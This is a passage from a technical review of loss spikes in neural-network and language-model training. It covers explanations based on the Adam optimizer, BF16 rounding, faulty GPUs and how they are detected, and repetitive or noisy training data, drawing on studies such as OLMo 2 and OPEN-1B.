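Adam's running average of squared gradients, $v$, rises only when the current squared gradient exceeds it. When $\beta_2$ is 0.99, $v$ can fall by at most 1% per step, so during a long decline the gradient is usually well below $\sqrt{v}$. Once the effective learning rate crosses the threshold, the gradient starts to grow, but it is still so small that $v$ keeps falling. The effective learning rate therefore keeps rising when it should fall.

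In one run the spike began at epoch 782 (an epoch here is a single step), but the average kept falling until epoch 845. Its square root was shrinking by 0.5% per step, enough to raise the effective learning rate by up to another 37% over those 63 steps. Then the gradient exceeded the average, the average rose quickly, and the loss came down again.

With the settings changed to $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the average followed the gradient closely. The loss oscillated mildly and did not spike.

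### From one weight to 187 million

Bai and colleagues then looked for the same sequence in neural networks. In a two-layer network that learned a mathematical function, the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian soon levelled off, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian adjusted for Adam's scaling kept climbing as the average of squared gradients fell. The adjusted eigenvalue crossed the threshold at epoch 179, the loss spiked at epoch 184, and the loss resumed falling at epoch 206. The loss surface had stopped getting sharper well before the spike, contrary to an older explanation that spikes occur because the surface becomes more sharply curved as the loss gets lower. Raising $\epsilon$, the small constant in Adam's denominator, to 0.1 at the start of the spike removed the spike, because a larger constant limits how much a shrinking average can enlarge the steps.

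Next they trained a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with about 10 million parameters on 900,000 synthetic sequences designed for studying reasoning. The data contained no scraped text, but the loss still spiked seven times. Before each spike, Adam's average of squared gradients for the embedding weights and some of the attention weights shrank to 0.999003 of its previous value at each step. This ratio is almost exactly $\beta_2$, which was 0.999, so the current gradients were adding almost nothing to the average.

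Random batches make the curvature estimate noisy, so the researchers counted only crossings that lasted three steps in a row. The resulting indicator matched all seven spikes. Although they call it a predictor, its value at each step depends on that step and the ones just before and after it, so it can confirm a spike as the spike begins but cannot give advance warning. Retraining the model with $\beta_2$ lowered to 0.9 greatly reduced the spikes.

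The largest test used a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text. The loss spiked several times with $\beta_2$ at 0.999, and lowering $\beta_2$ consistently made spikes rarer on the same corpus. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) had reported a similar effect in models trained on images with captions. Spikes in those models became more common with a larger model, a larger batch or a higher learning rate. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 reduced them, although lowering it too far slowed training.

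These results show that an optimizer setting can change the number of spikes on the same corpus. The data may still have played a part, because a lower $\beta_2$ also protects a model against unusual batches. When a weight's gradient jumps from 0.001 to 1, as in the earlier example, lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95 cuts the weight's first step after the jump from about three times the learning rate to about 0.45 times, because the average of squared gradients responds much faster. An engineer who stops the spikes by lowering $\beta_2$ could therefore have fixed a purely internal instability or made the model less sensitive to bad batches.

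Lowering $\beta_2$ does not always prevent spikes either. Bai and colleagues note that many recent language models use values of 0.95 or lower, but Meta's 546-billion-parameter model still spiked at 0.95. The theory is also less certain for large networks. The formal proof covers the one-weight case, and the researchers acknowledge that changes in the loss surface probably act together with Adam's average in real training. They report a detailed curvature analysis of one representative spike in the 187-million-parameter model, but this analysis requires a great deal of computation for much larger models.

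### An earlier theory in which a batch triggers the spike

Molybog and colleagues had already attributed loss spikes to Adam in 2023, but in their theory an unusual batch still triggers the spike. The instability begins in early layers that have learned useful features and whose gradients have become tiny. In the 546-billion-parameter model, four layers had gradient norms below $\epsilon$, which was $10^{-8}$. When gradients are that small, $\epsilon$ dominates Adam's denominator and the weights hardly move.

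For example, a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$ moves by about 1% of the learning rate per step. If its gradient jumps to $10^{-6}$, which is still very small, Adam moves it by about 43% of the learning rate at that step, using Meta's settings. The constant no longer keeps the update small, and thousands of neighbouring weights may start moving at the same time.

While such a layer is nearly frozen, its gradients stay almost the same from step to step, especially when large batches average out the noise. If $\epsilon$ then becomes negligible, Adam gives almost every weight in the layer a step of the same size, regardless of its gradient's size, and the gradients' signs determine the layer's direction. Molybog and colleagues argue that this raises the loss, which produces larger gradients and spreads the disturbance. Eventually the gradients vary enough from step to step for training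 to return to normal.

Their measurements offer some support. They found layers whose updates had the predicted two-peaked distribution, with most weights moving up or down by about the same amount. Such layers became more common as the larger models trained. They found no such layers in the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, which did not spike. However, the models also differed in batch size, which was 65,536 for the largest and 2,048 for the smallest.

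The mathematical argument for why the loss rises is weaker, because it relies on the claim that a random vector in many dimensions is almost at right angles to the vector of its signs. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is about 0.8, so they point in broadly similar directions. (The cosine is lower if a few entries dominate.) A step along the signs would then usually still point downhill, and the loss would rise because the step was too long for the curvature, which is the threshold explanation again.

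In both theories, spikes begin with shrinking gradients in part of the network, which Bai and colleagues saw before the spike they examined in their 187-million-parameter model. In the 2023 theory, a rare batch then pushes the gradients back above $\epsilon$, whereas in the 2026 theory no unusual batch is needed, because Adam's average keeps falling until the effective steps are too long.

Either theory fits PaLM's replay control, but they predict different results from skipping batches. Skipping should prevent a spike triggered by a rare batch. If Adam's average of squared gradients has fallen too far, skipping should at best delay the spike, as Chen and colleagues found. Both mechanisms may occur in practice. The falling average seems most important at a $\beta_2$ of 0.999. At 0.95 the average effectively covers only about twenty steps, so it should lag less, and a rare batch may matter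 more.

### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Training can also fail when a model is made larger, even on data that trained smaller versions without trouble. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. They trained models of many sizes on a single text corpus, at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They studied slow divergence rather than short spikes, but their experiments clearly show training failing because of the settings.

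One of the failures starts in the attention layers, where a Transformer decides how much each token should draw on the others. From each token the layer computes two vectors, a query and a key. The attention logit between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A softmax function then turns a token's logits into attention weights that add up to 1. Two weight matrices produce the queries and keys, so doubling both matrices quadruples the logits.

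Suppose a token has logits of 2 and 1 for two other tokens. It gives them 73% and 27% of its attention. After both matrices double, the logits are 8 and 4, and the shares are 98% and 2%. After another doubling, the logits are 32 and 16, and the first token gets more than 99.9999%. At that point small changes to the weights barely affect the shares, so gradient descent has almost no signal to correct them. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this quadratic growth causes the instability, which other researchers had first seen in a 22-billion-parameter vision model.

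The remedy is QK-norm, which rescales the query and key vectors before multiplying them, so that larger matrices no longer inflate the logits. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without QK-norm, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model that used it trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. A longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, also helped.

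The researchers then extrapolated the growth of the attention logits in small models to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and a training run confirmed it. They based this prediction on the model's size and learning rate, with no change in the data. A later controlled experiment used attention logits to distinguish a high learning rate from noisy data.

### Spikes when the batch size changes

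In *COPUS*, loss spikes are most visible when the training software changes the batch size, and all of them subside within a few steps. As training progresses, the software increases the batch size by at most a factor of two at a time. It raises the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch size raises the learning rate by 41% in a single step. The software does not reset the order of the data when it changes the batch size. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

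*COPUS* attributes these spikes to the optimizer, citing Bai and colleagues. When the learning rate goes up, Adam's average still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are too long until it catches up. The paper does not test this by changing the batch size while holding the learning rate fixed. The delay may also shorten the steps at first, because a larger batch averages out more noise and usually has a smaller gradient, which would leave the old average too high. The jump in the learning rate is enough to explain the spikes if training was already close to the threshold. Spikes also appeared less often between batch-size changes, and *COPUS* identifies no specific cause for those.

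### MIST: a search for the responsible molecule

The most thorough search for bad data in a spiking run comes from chemistry. Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, trained MIST, a family of models that learn from molecules written as strings of text. The molecules came from a database that a computer had generated by combining known building blocks according to established chemical reactions, so the usual faults of web data were unlikely. Nonetheless, the loss jumped during training and did not recover by itself. The researchers call these jumps spikes, although they were closer to divergences. They tested a long list of possible causes:

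| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Full 32-bit precision | No effect |
| Hardware | Supercomputers with different chips | Spikes on all of them |
| Learning rate | Much lower rate | No spikes, but slower training and a higher final loss |
| Weight decay | Stronger decay | Later spikes |
| Depth | Fewer than 10 layers | No spikes |
| Initial weights | Smaller random spread | No improvement |
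| Batch size | Smaller batches | Earlier spikes |
| Text encoding | Different tokenizers | Spikes with all of them |
| Data | Search for a responsible example; different shuffling seeds | No example found; spikes with several seeds |

The shuffling test rules out one unlucky order of the data as the cause, but not a bad molecule, because every shuffled version contains the same molecules. A search that finds no bad examples is also inconclusive, especially in a dataset of billions.

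The team stabilized training without cleaning the data, which is stronger evidence that corrupted data did not cause the instability. They moved the normalization layers to rescale the numbers entering each block of the network, and lowered $\beta_2$ in LAMB, an Adam-like optimizer for large batches. Experiments with the individual changes indicated that both were important.

The same kind of normalization may have caused spikes in a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. *IntFold* (2025), the report on this model, suggests that normalizing only the inputs of each block let values build up through the network. Adding normalization after the blocks as well, together with QK-norm, made the spikes much rarer. An engineer who didn't know this might well have blamed the data, because particular samples produced abnormally large internal values just before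 the gradients exploded. The training software skipped any sample that produced a value above 40,000, but the size of these values depended on the model's weights as well as on the sample.

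## Rounding errors and faulty chips

Rounding errors and faulty chips both make the arithmetic wrong, so they can raise the loss even when every training example is what the developers intended. The MIST team tested both as possible causes of its loss spikes and found that neither was responsible, but one or the other has caused spikes in other runs.

### How a computer rounds

Computers store weights and activations as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation, with a sign, a limited number of digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number and BF16 uses 16. Both use eight bits for the exponent, so they cover about the same range of sizes, but FP32 has 23 bits for the fraction and BF16 has only seven. Large models mostly train with BF16 calculations because BF16 needs less memory and runs much faster.

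With seven fraction bits, BF16 can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. For numbers from $2^e$ up to $2^{e+1}$, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$2^{e-7}$$

Adjacent BF16 values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. In that higher range, adjacent FP32 values are about 0.0001 apart.

Chen and colleagues give an example of the damage this can do. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits of 0 and 1. The softmax function gives them probabilities of about 27% and 73%. It depends only on the difference between the logits, so subtracting 1,025 from both shouldn't change the probabilities. The logits become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 can store the second exactly, but it rounds the first to −1,024 too, so the model gives each token a probability of 50%. If the second token is correct, the loss rises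 from 0.31 to 0.69 nats. Softmax software usually starts by subtracting the largest logit, but that can't restore a difference already lost to rounding.

### Divergence after a long healthy run

Chen and colleagues mainly study a failure they call a time-bomb spike, though it is a delayed divergence, since the loss does not recover. They trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Two of the 404-million-parameter models had almost identical losses for most of a 96-billion-token run. Then the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its validation loss rose steadily.

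To test whether rounding was responsible, the researchers trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and varied the precision of the output layer, which computes the logits. The other layers used the standard mixed-precision setting, with weights stored in FP32 and converted to BF16 for calculation. They counted a run as failed if, in its second half, three consecutive evaluations were at least 0.01 nats worse than the run's best so far.

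| Output layer | Rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and calculated in BF16 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Stored in FP32, calculated in BF16 | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Stored and calculated in FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs with a BF16 calculation failed and all five FP32 runs stayed stable. The runs that stored the output layer in BF16 failed earliest. The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the precision of the calculation. Storing the output layer in BF16 also rounds its weights after every update, which could cause separate problems.

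### Why the logits drift

The large logits come from an interaction between the output layer and Adam. The output layer holds one vector $e_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is $z_i = e_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the output of the previous layer. The gradient for each vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The $p_i$ and the $y_i$ each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the average of the vectors.

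Adam breaks this balance because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and one coordinate of their vectors has steady gradients of −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Gradient descent moves the three weights by amounts that cancel out. Adam moves each by about the learning rate $\eta$, the first up and the other two down, so their average falls by about $\eta/3$ each step. Over many steps, the average vector $\mu$ can drift far from zero, and the average logit can drift with it.

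In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless. Removing $\mu$ from every vector changes each logit to

$$z_i' = z_i - \mu \cdot h$$

The same number is subtracted from every logit, so the softmax probabilities don't change. The gradient that the output layer passes back to the rest of the network doesn't change either, because the terms containing $\mu$ cancel. Without weight decay, the model would make the same predictions and learn in the same way however far the average had drifted.

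The drift matters because the gaps between the numbers BF16 can represent widen as the logits grow, while the differences between the logits may not. To measure the resulting error, Chen and colleagues regularly recomputed the logits in FP32 from the same values of $h$ and compared them with the BF16 logits. The discrepancy grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs did not fail, which is good evidence that drift alone is not enough to cause failure.

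Limiting the drift also worked. In the BF16 runs, three different remedies each prevented the failure with all five random seeds:

- subtracting the average vector after every step
- adding a penalty for large logits
- training the output layer with gradient descent and momentum in place of Adam

In a further test that complicates the explanation, the researchers corrected a separate rounding error in the gradient of the loss without changing the logit calculation. With the output layer stored in BF16, all five runs still failed, but later. In the standard mixed setting, none failed within the 16 billion tokens, even though the error in the logits kept growing. Rounding in the gradient therefore seems to have contributed to the failures in the setting that most large models use.

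It is also unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. In the standard setting, the lowest learning rate that caused a failure was 0.03, roughly 40 times the peak rate of the smallest K2-Horizon model. The researchers also used small batches and no weight decay, because earlier trials had shown that small batches hasten the failure and weight decay delays it. But longer training made the problem worse, and developers increasingly train models for longer than these experiments ran. The FP32 runs are known to be stable only over the length tested.

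### How often chips miscalculate

Rounding errors occur even when a chip performs low-precision calculations correctly, whereas a defective chip gives wrong results at any precision. When it does so without an error message, the failure is called silent data corruption. Most hardware failures are easier to notice. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model, on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, during which hardware failed about every 2.78 hours.

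Silent faults are much rarer. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in those 54 days to them, or one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, which would be about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

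These figures are similar but measure different things. Meta's six faults interrupted training, whereas ByteDance's detection system also found faults nobody would otherwise have noticed. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused an observable training failure, such as a loss of NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). On a 10,000-GPU cluster, that would be one visible failure about every seven weeks. Hardware faults of this kind probably cause only a small share of the spikes in large runs, though a fault that caused a brief spike could have been recorded as silent.

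### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. Their software fixed the exact order of every operation, so healthy servers always produced the same numbers, down to the last bit. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

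The researchers first compared each faulty server's output with the correct output at every attention and feed-forward block, and used the correct output to continue so that errors could not build up. Three servers produced no errors in this test. On the worst, about 3% of the attention outputs were wrong. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. In a second test, they let errors build up within a step and then reset the weights. The largest gradient error was only 5.1% of the true gradient's norm.

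Finally, they let the errors accumulate over a whole training run. The pre-training loss curves from all 15 servers were nearly identical to the healthy one, so the fault did not show in the loss. But the weights steadily drifted away from the healthy model's. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly.

The weights drifted at similar speeds on most servers, although some servers made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that once a fault pushes training onto a slightly different path, the two models keep moving apart without further errors. This doesn't necessarily make the model worse. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset, the loss again looked normal on every faulty server. Most of the resulting models answered 14% to 17% of the test questions differently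 from the healthy server's model, but their accuracy was similar. Shuffling the training examples differently on the healthy server changed nearly 19% of the answers.

Some of the faults did show up in the loss on another fine-tuning task, which used the reading-comprehension dataset CosmosQA. The loss spiked on at least three of the 15 servers. The model recovered when the spike came midway through training, but on one server the spike came near the end, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with about 91% for the healthy server's model.

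These experiments may understate how often faults cause spikes, because the pre-training runs were short and the models fairly small. But each model trained entirely on one faulty server, which should make the effects easier to see than in a run where thousands of healthy machines contribute to each gradient.

### The same faults under a higher learning rate

Training settings partly determine whether a chip's errors show up in the loss. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained a language model for 5,000 steps on 12 faulty servers and compared the final losses with a healthy server's. They counted a loss as significantly worse if it was more than 0.5% higher.

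| Learning rate | $\beta_2$ | Healthy server's final loss | Worst faulty server | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | Diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | 0.27% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | 3.08% higher | 6 |

Raising the learning rate or $\beta_2$ also caused more spikes on the healthy server, so the faults seem to have aggravated an existing instability. This makes it hard to name a single cause, and an engineer could stop the spikes by lowering the learning rate without discovering that a chip was defective.

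Faulty hardware could also cause spikes. The researchers continued training from a healthy server's checkpoint with a learning rate of 0.002 and a $\beta_2$ of 0.99. The loss had no significant spikes on the healthy server, but it spiked severely on many of the faulty ones.

A larger model trained on one faulty server had huge gradient spikes and a gradually rising loss, then produced NaN. Skipping the steps that produced NaN did not stop training from diverging later. Chen and colleagues had also found that skipping batches only postponed their spikes, so the failure of skipping does not show whether the arithmetic or the optimizer is at fault.

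### Ten runs from one checkpoint

A loss spike that repeats after a restart can still come from faulty hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a production model at ByteDance whose loss spiked sharply, then spiked again when engineers restarted from the same checkpoint. After those two runs, they might reasonably have blamed the data. But the third and fourth runs were normal, and four more of the ten runs (the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth) spiked at completely different steps from the first two. The engineers suspected the hardware, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

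The K2-Horizon flagship behaved differently. Its loss spiked repeatedly at almost the same step, but a chip that always fails on particular inputs could produce that pattern too.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well ordinary monitoring finds defective GPUs. Watching the loss and the gradient norm caught 25% of the defective GPUs confirmed in production. When they injected artificial faults, watching the loss caught 16% of them, on average 127 steps after the fault. A checkpoint saved 100 steps before detection, which is how far back Google went with PaLM, would already contain the damage.

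### Finding the chip

The newer detection systems look for wrong calculations directly. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first models of that name, describes replaying computations deterministically and scanning idle machines for faults. ByteDance's SDCHunter, described by Zheng and colleagues, runs when something suspicious happens, such as a loss spike. It splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same batches. They should produce identical numbers, so a mismatch points to a group of machines. The system then compares that group's calculations with a healthy group's, layer by layer, until it finds the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it.

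SDCHunter found every confirmed faulty GPU in production, but this is weak evidence that it misses few, since many of those GPUs were presumably confirmed because SDCHunter had found them. Its 91% detection rate on injected faults is more informative.

Aegis, the system that Lei and colleagues built, runs continuously and slowed production training by 0.86%. One of its checks uses a property of matrix multiplication. For matrices $A$ and $B$ and a column of ones $\mathbf{1}$,

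$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The left side adds up each row of the finished product, and the right side computes the same totals with much less computation. A difference between them suggests that the multiplication went wrong, but ordinary rounding also causes small differences. To be detected reliably, a fault had to be about 10,000 times larger with BF16 totals than with FP32 totals. Aegis therefore uses FP32 totals. It also repeats the suspicious part of the calculation before reporting a fault.

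The other check by Aegis compares two versions of the same intermediate results, which should match exactly. The training software often produces both versions anyway, because it discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents.

Two other papers tested artificial faults in small language models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that faults caused brief spikes in the loss, the gradient norm and the attention logits, as well as NaN values and lasting changes to the weights. It proposes watching for updates that look harmful and recomputing the latest step, which works because an intermittent fault will probably not recur. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a fault's effect depends on its location. Errors in calculating the queries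 and keys of an attention layer caused persistent deviations, so the system recomputes that part. Its protections slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

### Separating arithmetic from data

Before blaming a batch, engineers can repeat the failure with the same checkpoint and the same batches while changing only the arithmetic. The likely results are:

| Repeat of the same steps | Rounding | Faulty chip | Bad batch |
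|---|---|---|---|
| On the same machines | Same failure | Failure may move or vanish | Same failure |
| On healthy machines | Same failure | No failure | Same failure |
| On healthy machines at higher precision | Later failure or none | No failure | Same failure |

A failure that persists through all three tests could still come from the weights, the settings, the software or the batch. But it would justify the kind of test Google ran on PaLM, which used the same batches with a different checkpoint.

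Engineers can also check for a rounding problem more quickly by recomputing the logits of a single step in FP32, as Chen and colleagues did, and seeing how far they differ from the originals. To show that rounding causes the failure, they still have to repeat the run at the higher precision. They should do this on machines known to be healthy, because a different precision may use different circuits. Zheng and colleagues found GPUs that multiplied matrices correctly in BF16 but wrongly in FP32.

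Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because the order of additions affects the rounding. If a computer rounds to BF16 after each addition, $(1024 + 3) + 3$ gives 1,024, but $1024 + (3 + 3)$ gives 1,032. When thousands of GPUs add their gradients together, a change in the network between them can change the order. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of operations in all its production training, which slowed steps by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

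Even an exact repeat may miss an intermittent fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and the loss went wrong only once. Standard diagnostics are not a reliable substitute, because the manufacturer's tests identified only two of eight faulty machines. A mismatch does not always mean a faulty chip. One of Aegis's alarms came from a software bug that had overwritten the wrong part of memory.

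A chip that fails only on certain inputs is the case most likely to mislead an engineer. Lei and colleagues scaled the matrices in a multiplication up and down on one faulty GPU, and errors appeared only in certain ranges of values. A harmless batch that produced such values could cause a spike each time it reached that GPU, and skipping the batch would prevent the spike. Only rerunning the batch on other machines would show that the data was not at fault.

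## Repeated text in OLMo 2 and random noise in a controlled experiment

Engineers who searched the data after a spike have so far mostly found nothing wrong or traced the spike to something else. The best evidence that text itself can destabilize training comes from the OLMo 2 team, which kept finding repeated text in batches where the loss spiked, and from an experiment that deliberately added random noise to clean data.

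### Repeated phrases in the spiking batches

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data and logs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute investigated spikes in an earlier model, OLMo-0424, before training OLMo 2, whose models have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. While OLMo-0424 was training, the loss spiked frequently and the gradient norm spiked even more often. Larger models had more spikes. The gradient norm also rose slowly throughout the run.

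The OLMo 2 team found many long stretches of text in the batches where spikes occurred that repeated the same n-gram (a sequence of $n$ consecutive tokens) over and over. A data file full of zeros would contain this kind of repetition, as would a web page that repeats one menu entry many times.

The same repeated text did not always cause a spike. Some sequences caused one in a larger model but not in a smaller model trained on the same data. Others caused a spike in one data order but not after reshuffling. The team also found the same sequences in batches that did not cause a spike. This fits the explanation suggested by PaLM's replays, that a spike requires both a particular batch and a model in a susceptible state.

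Finding repeated text in the spiking batches is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary batches may contain it too. The 7B model's batches held 1,024 sequences each, so if one sequence in a thousand contained a long repetition, about 64% of batches would include at least one. Walsh and colleagues do not say how common repetition was in batches without spikes, but they have stronger evidence from removing the repeated text.

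### The filter and its effect

The team deleted every document in which an n-gram of 1 to 13 tokens occurred 32 or more times in a row. A 13-token phrase repeated 32 times fills 416 tokens, about a tenth of a 4,096-token training sequence. As a safeguard, the training software also detected such repetitions as it loaded the data and masked them. Masking excludes text from the loss, so the model learns nothing from predicting it.

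Walsh and colleagues tested the masking by comparing the gradient norm in two runs, one with the mask and one without. Masking removed many of the spikes but not all, and it had no effect on the slow rise in the gradient norm. The team shows both curves but does not count the spikes, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The OLMo filter excludes text based on its content, whereas the filter that Chen and colleagues used left out tokens with extreme losses. The OLMo filter's success is therefore better evidence that something in the text contributed to the spikes.

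The mask can also remove text that researchers want the model to learn. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) planted documents in the training data of a small OLMo 2 model to study what traces they left. The mask blocked 43 chunks of planted text from 18 documents. Two documents that appeared only once lost their only chunk, so they had no effect on the weights. An investigator who finds a suspicious document in a dataset should therefore check whether the model learned from it.

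### Why repetition might cause a spike

Walsh and colleagues do not propose a mechanism. It is odd that repeated text causes spikes, because text that is easy to predict should produce only a small gradient.

One possible explanation is that a model that misses the pattern makes the same mistake thousands of times in one batch. In varied text, the gradients from different tokens point in different directions and partly cancel. Suppose each token's gradient has a size of 1 and the directions are independent. A batch for the 7B model contains about 4.2 million tokens, so the average gradient would have a size of

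$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1{,}024 \times 4{,}096}} = \frac{1}{2{,}048}$$

If one of the 1,024 sequences is one token repeated throughout, and its gradients all point the same way, that sequence alone would add 1/1,024 to the average, twice as much as the rest of the batch combined. Real gradients are not independent, so the true ratio would be different, but the example shows how one document could dominate a large batch. It would also explain why the same text is harmless at other times, since the effect depends on whether the model currently mispredicts the repeated token.

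The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) provides some support from a more recent model. It traces two loss spikes to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token filling the model's whole context. Both spikes came at the very beginning of training, when a model has probably not yet learned to continue a repetition.

Mellum 2 also had a data fault that made the loss fall. Its developers had sorted the documents in a way that put duplicates next to each other, at about the same position in each of the 16 files used for a training phase. The loss dipped briefly 16 times per phase, presumably because a text is easier to predict when the model has just seen a copy of it. The dips were small and had no measurable effect on training. Their regular spacing is a much clearer sign of a data problem than an isolated spike, because a fault in the weights or the hardware is unlikely to recur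 at the same point in each file.

### What the other changes contributed

OLMo 2 trained far more smoothly than OLMo-0424, but the n-gram filter was only one of many changes. Walsh and colleagues compared the two using a spike score, the percentage of steps at which a value lies at least seven standard deviations from its average over the last 1,000 steps, so a score of 0.40 means one step in 250.

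| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| Same random spread (0.02) for all initial weights | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Normalizing the outputs of each block, with QK-norm | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| No weight decay on the token embeddings | 0.16 | 0.092 |
| Removing repeated n-grams | Not given | Not given |

The scores show that three changes unrelated to the content of the data also reduced spikes. They are not comparable between rows, because the team shortened the warm-up in the initialization test to make spikes appear quickly. In that test, the new initialization cut the score by more than 90%, and the loss did not spike at all. The same spread of 0.02 had been far too wide for the 104-billion-weight predecessor of BLOOM, so no single value suits every model. Neither normalizing the outputs nor QK-norm worked well without the other.

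Chen and colleagues stopped spikes by adding learnable multipliers to the normalization layers. OLMo-0424's normalization layers had no learnable weights, but Walsh and colleagues found no difference when they replaced them with a type that has such weights. The results may conflict because Chen and colleagues trained much smaller models at extreme learning rates.

A high learning rate could still destabilize OLMo 2. When the team raised the peak rate to ten times the 7B model's usual value, the loss spiked several times during the warm-up and did not fully recover.

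### The two skipped batches in OPEN-1B

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a training run with very few signs of trouble. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps. Their training software makes every step reproducible to the last bit, even on different kinds of chip.

The software monitored the gradient norm, which had a median of 0.13. If the norm exceeded 1, the software shrank the gradient to a norm of 1, a common precaution called clipping. If the norm exceeded 5, the software skipped five steps. Only two batches in the run triggered a skip, with norms of 5.78 at step 1,782 and 6.88 at step 43,737, so the software skipped ten steps in total.

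After the warm-up, clipping was needed at 0.16% of steps, and never at two steps in a row. Donaghy and colleagues think this pattern fits batches with few distinct tokens, or some other oddity in the text, better than an unstable model. They are guessing from the shape of the curve, but the data and the replay software are public, so anyone could check by reading the text in the two skipped batches.

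OPEN-1B probably trained on some of the repetitive text that OLMo 2 left out. Two-thirds of its data came from DCLM-Baseline, the web collection that supplied about 95% of OLMo 2's. Donaghy and colleagues relied on DCLM-Baseline's existing filtering and added three simple filters, none of which detects repetition. The model still trained with almost no trouble. It is smaller than the main OLMo 2 models, which should help, and it uses QK-norm and several other stabilizing techniques. Perhaps a sufficiently stable model doesn't need the n-gram filter, although nobody seems to have tested this by training OPEN-1B with and without it.

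Problems with 8-bit computation, not the data, caused the project's serious instabilities. In an earlier attempt, the gradient norm of the first layers exceeded 1,000 after about 2,000 steps. The engineers replaced one component at a time, including the software that chooses the data, and traced the problem to the method for rounding weights to 8-bit integers. In another attempt, the gradient norm began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens because the 8-bit attention code was returning gradients of zero for the queries.

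### Adding noise to clean text

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added a known amount of noise to clean text so they could measure how much harm the noise does. Inspecting real batches doesn't allow this measurement, because nobody knows exactly how much bad text the data contained. The researchers took their clean text from the training data of Meta's Llama 4 and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters.

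The noise consisted of tokens drawn at random, each with equal probability, from a chosen list called the noise vocabulary. In most of the experiments, the researchers inserted these tokens at random positions within each document. For a document of $n$ tokens and a target noise share of $\alpha$, they inserted

$$\frac{n\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. At a noise share of 55%, a 1,000-token document gains about 1,222 noise tokens and grows to 2,222. All the original words are still there, in their original order, with garbage scattered between them.

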